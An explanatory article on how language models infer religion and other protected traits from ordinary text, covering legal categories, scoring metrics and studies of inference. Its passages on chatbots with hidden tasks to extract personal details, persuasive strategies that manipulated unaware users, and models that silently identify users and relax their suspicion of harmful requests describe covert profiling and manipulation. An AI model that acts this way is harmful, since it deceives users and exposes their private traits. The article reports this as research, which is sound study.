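# How language models infer religion and other protected traits from ordinary text

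## Protected traits and what it means to infer them

Trait inference means guessing a personal characteristic of a writer, such as religion, political opinion, ethnicity or health, from text that does not state it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make such guesses from ordinary posts, emails and chat messages. An invented message to some colleagues shows how little text it can take:

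> No lunch for me till the 19th, so I can cover the desk at noon if somebody takes my shift the morning after. Might be the 20th, depends on the moon. Mum has been cooking for days.

The writer never mentions religion, but the skipped lunches, the date that depends on the moon and the cooking will make anyone who knows a little about Islam think of Ramadan, the month of daytime fasting, and of the feast that follows once observers have sighted the new moon. These details are cues, which are features of a text that are more common in writing by people with a trait than in writing by others. Cues don't prove that the writer has the trait. This writer may be devout, or may have lost their faith and still keep the fast for their mother's sake.

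If the message had opened with "As a Muslim", it would have explicitly disclosed the writer's religion, and a program that returned "Muslim" would only be reading it off. A model can also produce a person's religion without seeing any message, because it memorised a passage stating it from a web page in its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes memorisation, which can expose only what was in the training data, from inference, which works on any text given to the model. In the paper's example, a writer complains about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

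Researchers have studied memorisation far more than inference. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 48.4% dealt with the leakage of training data and 5.8% with the inference of personal attributes. They consider the risk of leakage overrated when it involves models repeating web text word for word.

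Disclosure and inference are hard to separate in real conversations. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age, gender and country in a survey. Before any filtering, 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. Zaman and Garimella then used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model (which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight), to find and remove messages in which people stated a demographic trait. The same model inferred people's countries from the remaining messages with a weighted F1 score (explained below) of 0.86 out of 1. Always answering "India" would have been right for 43% of the group.

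So deleting people's explicit statements about themselves does not hide their country. Some of that score may still come from reading a stated location rather than inferring it, though. The filter looked for declarations of age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, but not residence. Zaman and Garimella also searched for place names, but their methods describe this as part of counting disclosures, not as a reason to drop messages, so a message that named the writer's city could have stayed in.

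### The traits that law protects

A protected trait is a characteristic that law shields from discrimination or from unwanted processing. Those are two separate aims, and the lists that go with them overlap without matching. On the data protection side, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) singles out "special categories" of personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* lists them:

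- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic data, and biometric data that serve to identify a person
- health
- sex life or sexual orientation

The regulation's *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* bans processing such data, with exceptions that include the person's explicit consent. For origin, opinions, beliefs and union membership, the ban covers data "revealing" the trait, which could include data that doesn't state the trait but lets a reader deduce it.

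Discrimination law covers a different set of traits. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, as reproduced in *Article 21* by the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA), forbids discrimination on grounds that include sex, age, language, disability, property and birth as well as religion, political opinion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Age and sex are therefore protected traits but not special-category data. Trade union membership is a special category that the Charter's article does not name.

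In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects workers from discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not political opinion. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the act, explains in its manual on religious discrimination, *Section 12* (2021), that a political philosophy does not count as a religious belief, although a political view can qualify if it is part of a comprehensive religious belief system. A program that labels an employee "socialist" therefore infers a special category of data under EU data protection law, but in most cases it does not infer a trait protected by Title VII.

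### Why religion is an awkward thing to guess

Unlike age, which has one correct value, religion combines belief, practice, community and ancestry, and a person can have some of these without the others. Title VII covers "all aspects of religious observance and practice, as well as belief", and it also protects people who have no religion. The EEOC manual describes a Seventh-day Adventist who eats no meat because she believes that scripture prescribes it. Her diet is a religious practice, though not all Adventists follow it and many people are vegetarian for their health. Whether a practice is religious in law depends on the person's motive. This complicates inference from text, because people write about what they eat and when they want a day off much more often than they explain why.

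A person's religion can also mean the community or family they come from. At the 2021 census, 42% of people in Northern Ireland described themselves as Catholic, according to FactCheckNI's *Does Northern Ireland have a majority Catholic population*. BBC News' *Census 2021* gave the share who either were Catholic or had grown up Catholic as 45.7%. Both figures are correct, because the region's statistics agency publishes "religion" and "religion or religion brought up in" as separate measures, as NISRA's *Census 2021 main statistics religion tables* show. For nearly four people in every hundred, the guess "Catholic" is therefore right by one measure and wrong by the other. Which measure matters depends on who is using the guess. A parish that wants to know who will come to Mass needs current belief, while someone looking for targets in a sectarian conflict will go by family background.

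The choice of labels can also hide important distinctions. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) turned the GDPR's categories into 50 group descriptions to test commercial language models for bias. Eight cover religion and philosophical belief: atheism, Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Hinduism, Buddhism, paganism and Indigenous beliefs. The list is reasonable for that purpose, but anyone who used it to score guesses about people's religion in Belfast would group Catholics and Protestants under Christianity and miss the difference that most people there would care about.

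A wrong guess about someone's religion can do as much harm as a right one. The EEOC explains that a complaint of discriminatory dismissal depends on the motive of the person who dismissed the worker, not on what the worker actually believes. If a manager read the message about the moon, assumed its writer was Muslim and cut their hours for that reason, the manager would have discriminated by religion even if the writer was an atheist.

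### How to score a guess

A language model is a program, trained on enormous quantities of writing, that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. The user supplies a prompt, which can include both an instruction and material to apply it to, and the model generates its answer piece by piece as a continuation of the prompt. If the user gives it the message above and asks for the writer's likely religion, it will usually name one.

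Counting correct answers is not enough to judge how well a language model infers a trait. In an invented example, 1,000 people have each written a few pages, and 50 of them have the trait.

| | Has the trait | Lacks the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "has it" | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Model answers "lacks it" | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the trait, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of people with the trait whom the model finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of people the model labels who have the trait, here 40 of 80, or 50%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F1 by labelling everybody.

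Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 950 in 1,000, or 95%. A program that ignored the text and always answered "lacks it" would have the same accuracy. That score is called the majority baseline, and for a rare trait it is so high that high accuracy alone is almost no evidence that a program can infer the trait from text.

Precision also depends on the base rate, even if the model stays the same. In the table, the model finds 80% of the people with the trait and wrongly labels about 4% of the rest. In a town of 1,000 where one person in a hundred has the trait, it would find 8 of the 10 who have it and wrongly label about 42 others, for a precision of 16%. If half of the residents had the trait, precision would be about 95%. Precision measured in one population therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, and this matters most for small religious minorities.

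A study with several classes has to average its scores across them. A macro average counts each class equally, and a weighted average counts each class by its size. In the invented example, the F1 for people without the trait is 0.97, so the macro F1 is 0.79 and the weighted F1 is 0.96. A weighted score can be high even when the model does poorly on one group. Zaman and Garimella report a weighted F1 of 0.76 for gender, but in the same test the model misclassified half of the women as men.

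These numbers all depend on ground truth, the labels that researchers treat as correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how models misjudge writers' ages, identifies a shared weakness in recent audits in this field: they use scraped or synthetic text, labeled from the writers' own statements or by another model. If another model supplied the labels, a high score may show little more than that the two models share assumptions.

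### From trained classifiers to written instructions

Long before chatbots, researchers inferred traits from online behaviour using classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes an early study that inferred bloggers' age and gender from the parts of speech, function words, hyperlinks and vocabulary in 71,000 blogs. Later studies used tweets and Facebook data. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 such studies. Of these, 241 covered gender, 157 age, 33 political orientation, 20 ethnicity and race, and only 8 religion. Some of the religion studies tried to sort Twitter users by faith.

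The imbalance was partly due to the supply of labels. An annual competition provided texts labeled for gender and age, but nobody did the same for religion. Researchers studying other traits often relied on people who had stated theirs, and these people are easier to classify. Hinds and Joinson describe a test on three sets of American Twitter accounts. Classifiers correctly identified the political side of 91% of politicians, 84% of users who stated it in their profiles, and 68% of users who often mentioned politics without declaring a side. Human judges assigned the labels for the last group.

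Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used Facebook Likes rather than text. They collected the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 each on average, in a table with a row for each user, a column for each of 55,814 Likes and a 1 wherever the user had clicked. They then used singular-value decomposition, a standard technique, to compress the columns into 100 components, each a pattern of Likes that tend to go together. For each yes-or-no trait, they fitted a formula that turned a user's components into a probability, and tested it on users left out of the fitting.

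The results for religion and politics are old, but people still cite them, often wrongly. The formula scored 82% at telling Christians from Muslims, among 18,833 users who had given one of those two religions in their profiles, 90% of them Christian. It scored 85% at telling Democrats from Republicans, among 9,752 users with political views in their profiles, 65% of them liberal. Both scores are values of a measure called AUC, not the share of people classified correctly. An AUC of 82% means that when one Christian and one Muslim are picked at random, the formula ranks the two correctly in 82% of such pairs. Guessing would score 50%. An accuracy of 82% would have been a poor result, because calling everyone a Christian would have been correct for 90% of the sample. The religion task was also easier than the real one, since it left out everybody who was neither Christian nor Muslim.

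The study's finding about cues has held up better. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay in the study had Likes for explicitly gay groups. The predictions relied on popular Likes, such as Britney Spears, that are only mildly informative individually but more informative when dozens are combined. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that avoiding openly gay content might not be enough to keep one's orientation private, and warned that even incorrect predictions could endanger a person's freedom or life.

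Anyone who wanted to repeat the 2013 study for another trait first had to find people who would reveal that trait. The study's samples ranged from 766 people, for whether their parents had stayed together, to 57,505 for gender. With general language models, Staab and colleagues point out, the person making the inference no longer has to collect training data or train a model. They tested models on Reddit profiles for eight attributes, including location, income and sex but not religion, and estimated that the models did the work at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and in 1/240 of the time. Mireshghallah and Li date the change to 2024 and stress that people with little technical skill can now do what used to take a specialist.

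The instruction can be short. The one in *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells a model to infer a single named attribute from the texts shown, answer "Unknown" if they do not support an inference, and give a confidence from 1 to 5 with a brief reason. It allows indirect clues if they are concrete, and includes the line "Do not guess from stereotypes." To ask about a different trait, the user changes the name of the attribute and a line of guidance.

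The older method of training a classifier for each trait still works. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) converted Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. These often beat a naive guess at traits such as gender and country of origin, though results varied a good deal between forums. People's writing has always contained such cues, but the difficulty of assembling labelled examples for each trait used to protect most writers. People who use a general language model no longer need to assemble those examples.

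## How a language model gets from a text to a guess

A language model guesses a writer's religion the way it produces any other answer, by continuing a text. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts a token's numbers according to the tokens before it. The word "moon" therefore ends up with different numbers after a mention of skipped lunches than after a mention of a telescope. The numbers at the end of the text determine how likely each possible next token is. If the text ends by asking for the writer's religion, the likely tokens are the names of religions, and the cues in the message make some names likelier than others.

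A language model learns to link cues to people during training. It is trained to predict the next token in enormous amounts of human writing, and what comes next depends partly on who is writing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says on its alignment research blog that predicting how a web forum discussion continues requires simulating the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and personality traits. A model that has learned what nurses or Texans tend to write can also guess from a text what kind of person wrote it.

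*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual prompt as a fixed opening, the person's texts and a fixed ending with instructions on what to return. The model often has to give its reasoning first, then its best guesses in order, and sometimes a confidence score, such as 4 out of 5. It generates all of these, including the score, by picking likely tokens, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the guess.

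Researchers who can see the model's probabilities can measure its confidence more directly. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a model multiple-choice questions about a user and recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter. Because the order of the options affects a model's answers, they rotated the options and averaged the results.

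### Kinds of cue

Staab and colleagues published invented comments, closely based on real ones from Reddit, that contain different kinds of cues. Some cues are in what the writer talks about. One commenter remembers watching the 1969 moon landing with their father while in first grade, which is enough to work out their age. Other cues are cultural references that few outsiders would make. A commenter who explains how to save on zone fares when travelling to the Stanley Park area probably lives in Vancouver.

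Style and dialect are clues to a writer's location even when the topic could come up anywhere. One commenter tells a group of people they deserve a seat and swears at "kaypoh" types, a Singaporean word for busybodies. The commenter also ends one sentence in "la" and another in "leh", which are further signs of Singapore.

The cues writers find hardest to notice are the things they take for granted. A Swiss student writes that "RS" was obligatory before university, without explaining that RS is the army's recruit school or that only men have to attend, but the label for the writer's sex is "male". The writer of the message about the moon in the previous section likewise expects colleagues to know why the date is uncertain.

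One comment can combine several of these and reveal more than the reader was looking for. In another example, the writer describes a long baptism by a priest who used a lot of holy water, and then being pushed in a pram around ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum. Staab and colleagues used the comment to test whether a model could infer the writer's location, which is Athens. The comment also suggests a Greek Orthodox upbringing.

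### Weighing cues together

A cue is strong evidence if it is much commoner among people with a trait than among everyone else. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is the share of people with the trait who produce the cue, divided by the share of people without it who do. To combine cues with the base rate, it is easiest to work in odds:

odds after the cues = odds before × likelihood ratio of cue 1 × likelihood ratio of cue 2

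In an invented town of 50,000 people, 1,000 are Muslim, so the odds that a random resident is Muslim are 1 to 49, or 2%. Everyone writes one message during Ramadan. Thirty percent of the Muslims mention going without lunch until a certain date, and so do 2% of the others, mostly people on diets. Muslims are therefore 15 times as likely to mention it. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 15 to 49, or a 23% chance that the writer of such a message is Muslim. A date that depends on the moon appears in 14% of the Muslims' messages and 2% of the others', a ratio of 7. If a message mentions both, multiplying again gives odds of 105 to 49, or 68%.

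That last step is a mistake. It assumes that the two cues are independent within each group, so that a non-Muslim who has mentioned skipping lunch is no more likely than any other non-Muslim to mention the moon. But the non-Muslims who skip lunch include a few who have lost their faith and keep the fast with their families, and they have every reason to mention the moon. The right ratio for the second cue compares only people who have already produced the first. If 20% of those Muslims and 10% of those non-Muslims mention the moon, the ratio is 2, and the odds are 30 to 49. Counting people gives the same answer:

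| Messages | Muslim writers | Other writers | Share by Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 49,000 | 2% |
| Mention skipping lunch | 300 | 980 | 23% |
| Mention lunch and the moon | 60 | 98 | 38% |

Anyone who answered "Muslim" for every message with both cues would be right about two times in five, but would believe they were right two times in three. A cue that only repeats an earlier one has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence, as when someone mentions the same fast in ten posts. A program that combines guesses over many texts is more likely to count such repeats as new evidence.

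GPT-4 had some of the statistical knowledge that goes into this sum, though a language model does not write the sum out. Staab and colleagues gave it a few census facts about each of 1,000 foreign-born residents of New York, such as their job, income or citizenship status, and asked for a missing one. On all five attributes tested, including race, GPT-4 did better than always guessing the most common answer. For place of birth, income and sex, it did nearly as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 census records. But the test used lists of facts, and a model that can use those may still misjudge how much evidence a turn of phrase provides.

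### The Reddit study

Later studies in the field followed the design of the main experiment by Staab and colleagues. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from 381 forums chosen as likely to contain personal details. They tested eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, current location and place of birth. They did not test religion or political opinion, so the accuracy figures don't show how well a model can infer either. Most profiles had fewer than 4,000 characters of text, and the longest had about 12,000.

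The researchers made the labels themselves by reading the comments. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models received only the comments and their dates. The researchers rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it had been to find. They scored the models on the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of.

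GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of these labels (top-1 accuracy), and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2% (top-3 accuracy). Its first guesses varied a good deal by attribute:

| Attribute | GPT-4, first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age (within five years) | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
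| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The top-3 figure is less impressive than it looks because about 40% of all the labels were for sex or relationship status, which had few options. Sex had two, so three guesses were almost certain to include the right one, and relationship status had only four.

The top-1 figure also counts both traits the model had to infer and traits stated in the text. Of the 1,184 labels the researchers collected, 311 were at the lowest difficulty level, which their guidelines define as information explicitly written in the text, and only 23 were at the highest. On the five attributes for which they report GPT-4's accuracy by difficulty, it fell from 85.0% at the lowest level to 69.2% at the highest, though not steadily. It was 84.2% at the second-highest level, where people often had to look something up, such as a local drink, but did not have to reason much.

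Because the labels came from readers rather than from the Reddit users, "correct" means that GPT-4 agreed with a careful human who had more information. A second labeller checked about a quarter of the dataset. The two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels where both were at least quite certain, and GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222.

A smaller test in the same paper avoids some of these problems. It used tweets from a 2018 author-profiling competition, which supplied its own labels and had equal numbers of men and women. Given 100 tweets per author, GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 90.2% of 1,900 authors, while random guessing would get about half right. The best competition entry, a program trained for that task, had reached 82.2% on a different sample.

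Two people spent 112 hours in total labelling the profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, and OpenAI's rate limit kept it from finishing sooner. Even a model that guessed somewhat worse than a person would make it practical to profile thousands of people whose writing nobody would have paid an investigator to read.

Later models are hard to compare with GPT-4, partly because Staab and colleagues keep the Reddit dataset private to protect the people in it. They released 525 invented examples instead, on which GPT-4 scored 73.7%. A newer model's score on those examples should be compared with that figure, not with the 85.5% GPT-4 scored on the Reddit dataset. Scoring methods also differ. Although *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) also reports top-1 and top-3 accuracy, it gives half a point for free-text guesses that are right but less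 precise. Staab and colleagues counted such guesses separately.

The clearest sign that larger models guess better comes from the original study, which tested nine models on the same profiles. The smallest version of Meta's Llama-2 got 51% and the largest got 66%, still well behind GPT-4. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and the best of them are unlikely to do worse than GPT-4 on those profiles. But the scores could not rise much further, because the human labellers disagreed on about a tenth of the labels they checked.

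### Chatbots that draw out cues

Besides reading what people wrote for others, a chatbot can steer a conversation towards the personal details it still lacks. To test this, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a public task of being an engaging conversation partner and a hidden task of finding out the user's location, age and sex. They thought it unethical to try this on real people, so GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal those facts. Over 224 conversations with 20 invented users, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time: 60.3% for location, 67.9% for sex and 49.6% for age.

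In one conversation, the invented user was a male software engineer in Zurich. He mentioned alpine peaks, then a foot of snow on his driveway, then Christmas markets with fondue, and the chatbot narrowed down his location each time. It also judged that he was more likely to be a man because he cleared snow, which was correct but relied on a stereotype. The simulation probably made the task easier than it would be with real people, because the simulated users had instructions to be specific and to let their answers strongly reflect their profiles, and the same model wrote both sides.

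*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested 84 real people with three language models and three kinds of task. The chatbot estimated how willing a user was to share and adapted its approach accordingly, while trying not to seem intrusive. This adaptive version obtained the specific information it targeted in 73.3% of cases on average. Persuasive strategies roughly tripled the amount of targeted information people gave, compared with a chatbot that had the same hidden aim but no strategy. Participants did not notice the manipulation and rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy.

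Zhang and colleagues counted it as a success when the user disclosed the information, so their figures do not measure inference. Inferring a trait from cues is easier for a chatbot than getting the user to disclose it, because the chatbot can change the subject before the user has said anything that feels private. It may not have to steer the conversation at all, given how much Zaman and Garimella could infer from people's ordinary ChatGPT histories.

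### Estimates that nobody asked for

In all these tests, the model was told to guess. Researchers have also looked for signs that chatbots estimate users' traits without being asked. Their main tool is the probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute while processing text. If a probe can tell men from women using activations alone, the activations contain information about gender.

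In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes of this kind on Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight chatbot. For each attribute, they used between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The best probe for each attribute was right for 94% to 98% of conversations. Always guessing the most common category would have been right for between 25% (age) and 50% (gender). Many people took this as proof that the chatbot had an internal representation of its user.

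Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows that it was not. Garg trained a classifier on nothing but counts of short sequences of words and letters in the same conversations, with no language model involved:

| Attribute | Word and letter counts | Probe after a question about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
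| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The best probes read the activations only after a prompt had asked the model about the user. The probes in the last column, which come closer to the case where nobody asks, did worse than counting words on every attribute. The role-played users had made their traits so obvious that counting words worked well. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on conversations written by one language model and tested it on another's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that it had partly learned the first model's habits rather than the users' traits. Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

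*What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports consistent evidence of such user models in several open-weight chatbots. But high probe scores alone would not answer Garg's objection, no matter how many chatbots were tested. A stronger test is to change the supposed estimate and see whether the chatbot behaves differently.

Holmov and colleagues built their method around that test, using two copies of the same model. The first copy processed a conversation, and a small trained component compressed its activations into 128 numbers. A second component added those numbers to the activations of the other copy, which had received only a multiple-choice question about the user. Any information that copy had about the user therefore had to come through the 128 numbers. The researchers trained the two components until the second copy gave the same answers that the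 model gives when it has the whole conversation. Once trained, the first component can extract the 128 numbers from a conversation without any question about the user.

They did this with three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using about 58,000 conversations and prompts, nearly half of them from real people's chats. The 13 attributes included gender and political orientation, but not religion. When they shifted the 128 numbers towards a different answer in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answer changed 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random shift of the same size. The estimates are not fully separate, because on average 37% of the answers about other attributes changed too.

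The shifts also affected what the model did. When Holmov and colleagues moved its estimate of the user's intent from hostile to benign, its refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Their evidence that editing its estimate of a protected trait changes ordinary replies is weaker and consists of examples, such as a different film recommendation.

Averaging the 128 numbers over all conversations gave a default user, whom the three models classified, with low confidence, as male, European, middle-income and apolitical. This default resembles the odds before any cue and probably reflects who was in the conversations. Probes trained on messages with artificial cues that declared or strongly suggested a trait scored 0.98 or 0.99 (macro F1) on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Reading off a trait seems to look quite different inside the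 model from inferring one, so studies that plant obvious cues may miss the inference they set out to find.

Holmov and colleagues used the model's own answers as ground truth because they wanted to know what it estimates about the user. None of these scores measures whether a model's estimates are correct.

Larger commercial models show similar effects in their behaviour. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a particular AI researcher. The models sometimes identify the person from an email address in the prompt, but they can also recognise some authors from writing style alone. According to Holmov and colleagues, the models in that study rarely mentioned identifying anyone. Similarly, a chatbot trained never to name a user's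 religion could still answer differently based on a guess about it, and the user would have no way of telling.

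## How the ability to infer traits is measured

In the Reddit study by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 guessed the writer's sex correctly in 97.8% of cases. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model, which got gender right for only 69% of the posts it answered. The tests differed in ways that can change a score as much as the choice of model does, so the lower score doesn't mean that models had become worse. GPT-4 read up to 12,000 characters by each writer, and its test included only writers whose sex a human reader had been able to work out. Claude read one post at a time, about 92 characters long on average, and its answers were checked against a survey the writers had completed.

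### Where the correct answers come from

Labels from human readers, as in the Reddit study, can be wrong, and they leave out any trait readers couldn't guess. Asking the writers about their own traits avoids both problems. The 1,000 people in the study by Pagan and colleagues had told the polling company YouGov their age, race, religiosity and six other characteristics, and researchers matched each person's answers to that person's Twitter account.

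Such data are rare. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test built around indirect clues in messages, audited 49 text collections and found few that combined reliable information about the writers with permission to redistribute their text. Pagan and colleagues cannot publish their linked data either, so others can't rerun the test on the same people. Survey panels also differ from the population of interest. This one was older and more politically centrist than Twitter's users in general.

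Researchers can collect far more labels by looking for people who describe themselves. According to *SPARC* (2026), which presents a collection of transcribed speech for similar research, the RedDust dataset covers more than 300,000 Reddit users. Its labels for age, gender, profession, hobbies and family status come from phrases in which users state these traits. *GraphProfiler* uses another dataset, PANDORA, whose labels come from "flair", the short tags Reddit users can display next to their names. These labels are fairly reliable, but they cover only people who chose to reveal the trait, and those people tend to be easier to classify.

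Community membership is easier to collect as a label but less reliable. A researcher might count everyone who posts in a forum for Catholics as Catholic, much as some studies label people's politics by the partisan forums they post in. But the forum will also attract people who are thinking of converting, have left the Church or want to argue. If the test then uses posts from the same forum, the model can get the label right just by recognising the subject.

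### Invented writers

Synthetic authors solve the privacy problem, because no real person can be exposed. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of synthetic comments, SynthPAI, in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, and several later studies reuse it. They had GPT-4 write 300 profiles, each with a description of the person's writing style and the eight attributes from the Reddit study, which don't include religion or political opinion. Language models then played these people in 103 simulated Reddit discussions, producing 7,823 comments. For each comment, the model received the profile, the style description, the discussion so far, and instructions to write something that strongly reflected the profile without stating any of the attributes.

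GPT-4 then tagged each comment with the attributes a reader could infer from it. A human reviewer checked every comment, corrected the tags and rated the difficulty of each inference from 1 to 5. Yukhymenko and colleagues combined the tags for each profile and kept only those that matched the profile's recorded attributes, which left 1,110 labels out of a possible 2,400.

Forty participants tried to tell the simulated users' comments from real Reddit comments and were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-4 was again the best model at inferring traits, with 76% accuracy, about ten points below its Reddit score. Weaker models' scores dropped by similar amounts. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute part of the drop to real users who give their age, location and income in a single post, which the simulated users were told not to do.

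SynthPAI is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how often a guess about a real person would be right. The human labels matched the profiles in 83% of cases, and the last filtering step discarded the rest, in which the writing had suggested the wrong answer to a careful reader. A model that guesses from stereotypes would fail on the same cases, and real populations include many people who don't write the way others expect. GPT-4 also wrote the profiles and proposed the labels, which may have made its own guesses look better.

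There is some direct evidence that traits are easier to infer from synthetic text than from real text. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators judged 1,983 personal attributes extracted from the chatbot conversations of 47 real and 30 synthetic users. They accepted a smaller share of the attributes from real users' conversations.

Two scores on SynthPAI may come from different tests. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) and *GraphProfiler* both use only 700 of the dataset's labels, so their results are not comparable with the original 76%.

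### What the model gets to read

A test of inference should leave out passages that state the trait. This matters most when the labels come from self-descriptions, because the model can otherwise find the sentence that supplied the label. *GraphProfiler* removes direct self-disclosures from its PANDORA comments, whereas the Reddit study leaves them in.

The amount of text per person varies widely between studies. A SynthPAI character has 26 comments on average, totaling about 2,800 characters. The 208 PANDORA users in *GraphProfiler* have about 450 comments each, and the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected contained nearly 1,200 messages per person before filtering. Per-person accuracy can therefore be based on a few paragraphs or on years of conversation.

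A model may also have seen the test texts, or other pages about the people who wrote them, during training. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues checked for this in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), using the related task of deciding whether a given person wrote a tweet. They repeated the test with tweets from January 2024 onwards, which they describe as well past the end of the models' training data. GPT-4's weighted F1 was 0.85, the same as its average on older tweets, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better than before. Memorised tweets therefore don't seem to explain those results, though recognising an author is a different task from inferring a trait. SynthPAI was new to every model in 2024, but its texts and answers have been public since, so newer models may have trained on them.

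The way a study handles abstentions can greatly change the accuracy it reports. The prompt in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, adapted from the Reddit study, introduces the task as a guessing game and asks for three guesses, so a model that follows it can't answer that it doesn't know. If a prompt does allow "unknown", researchers have to decide how to count it. Suppose a model names a trait for 200 of 1,000 people and gets 180 right. Its accuracy is 90% among the people it answered for, which matters to someone who wants a short list of targets, and 18% among everyone, which matters to someone who wants to sort a whole population.

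### When 79% is no better than a constant answer

Pagan and colleagues mainly studied how language models rank posts for a news feed. In a supplementary test, they asked three models to infer nine attributes of a post's author from its text alone. The dataset had 10,000 posts, about ten per author. The table shows the majority baseline and Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the posts it answered.

| Attribute | Commonest answer | Majority baseline | Claude's accuracy |
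|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White | 78.7% | 79% |
| Religiosity | Not religious | 60.2% | At or below baseline |
| Marital status | Married | 59.8% | At or below baseline |
| Gender | Female | 54.1% | 69% |
| Party | Democrat | 43.8% | At or below baseline |
| Education | Some college | 36.6% | At or below baseline |
| Ideology | Centre | 31.3% | 35% |
| Income | $30,000–60,000 | 30.3% | At or below baseline |
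| Age | 55–64 | 26.3% | At or below baseline |

Only gender and ideology show a real gain. The 79% accuracy for race comes almost entirely from White authors. Claude's recall was 96% for White authors, 22% for Hispanic authors, 17% for Black authors and between 0 and 3% for Asian, mixed-race and other authors. In 1,000 posts with the same mix of authors, Claude would correctly label about 756 of the 787 by White authors and about 27 of the 213 by everyone else. Its total of about 783 is four fewer than a program would get by always answering "White".

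Claude's macro-averaged recall over the six groups is at most 24%, compared with 17% for always giving the same answer, so Claude did pick up some signal. It gave an answer other than "White" for only 4% of White authors' posts, so it was at least four times as likely to answer "Black" for a Black author's post as for a White author's. But the panel had nine White authors for every Black author, so most of Claude's "Black" answers could be wrong even with a fourfold difference.

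The religiosity result doesn't show whether Claude could tell a Muslim from a Catholic, because the survey asked how religious people were, not which religion they had. Of the respondents, 60.2% were not religious, 20.4% somewhat religious, 12.4% religious and 7.0% very religious. A score at or below the baseline also doesn't prove that Claude found no evidence of religiosity. It could have correctly identified some of the very religious people and lost as many points by mislabelling people who were not religious. Recall for each group would show whether this happened, but Pagan and colleagues report it only for race.

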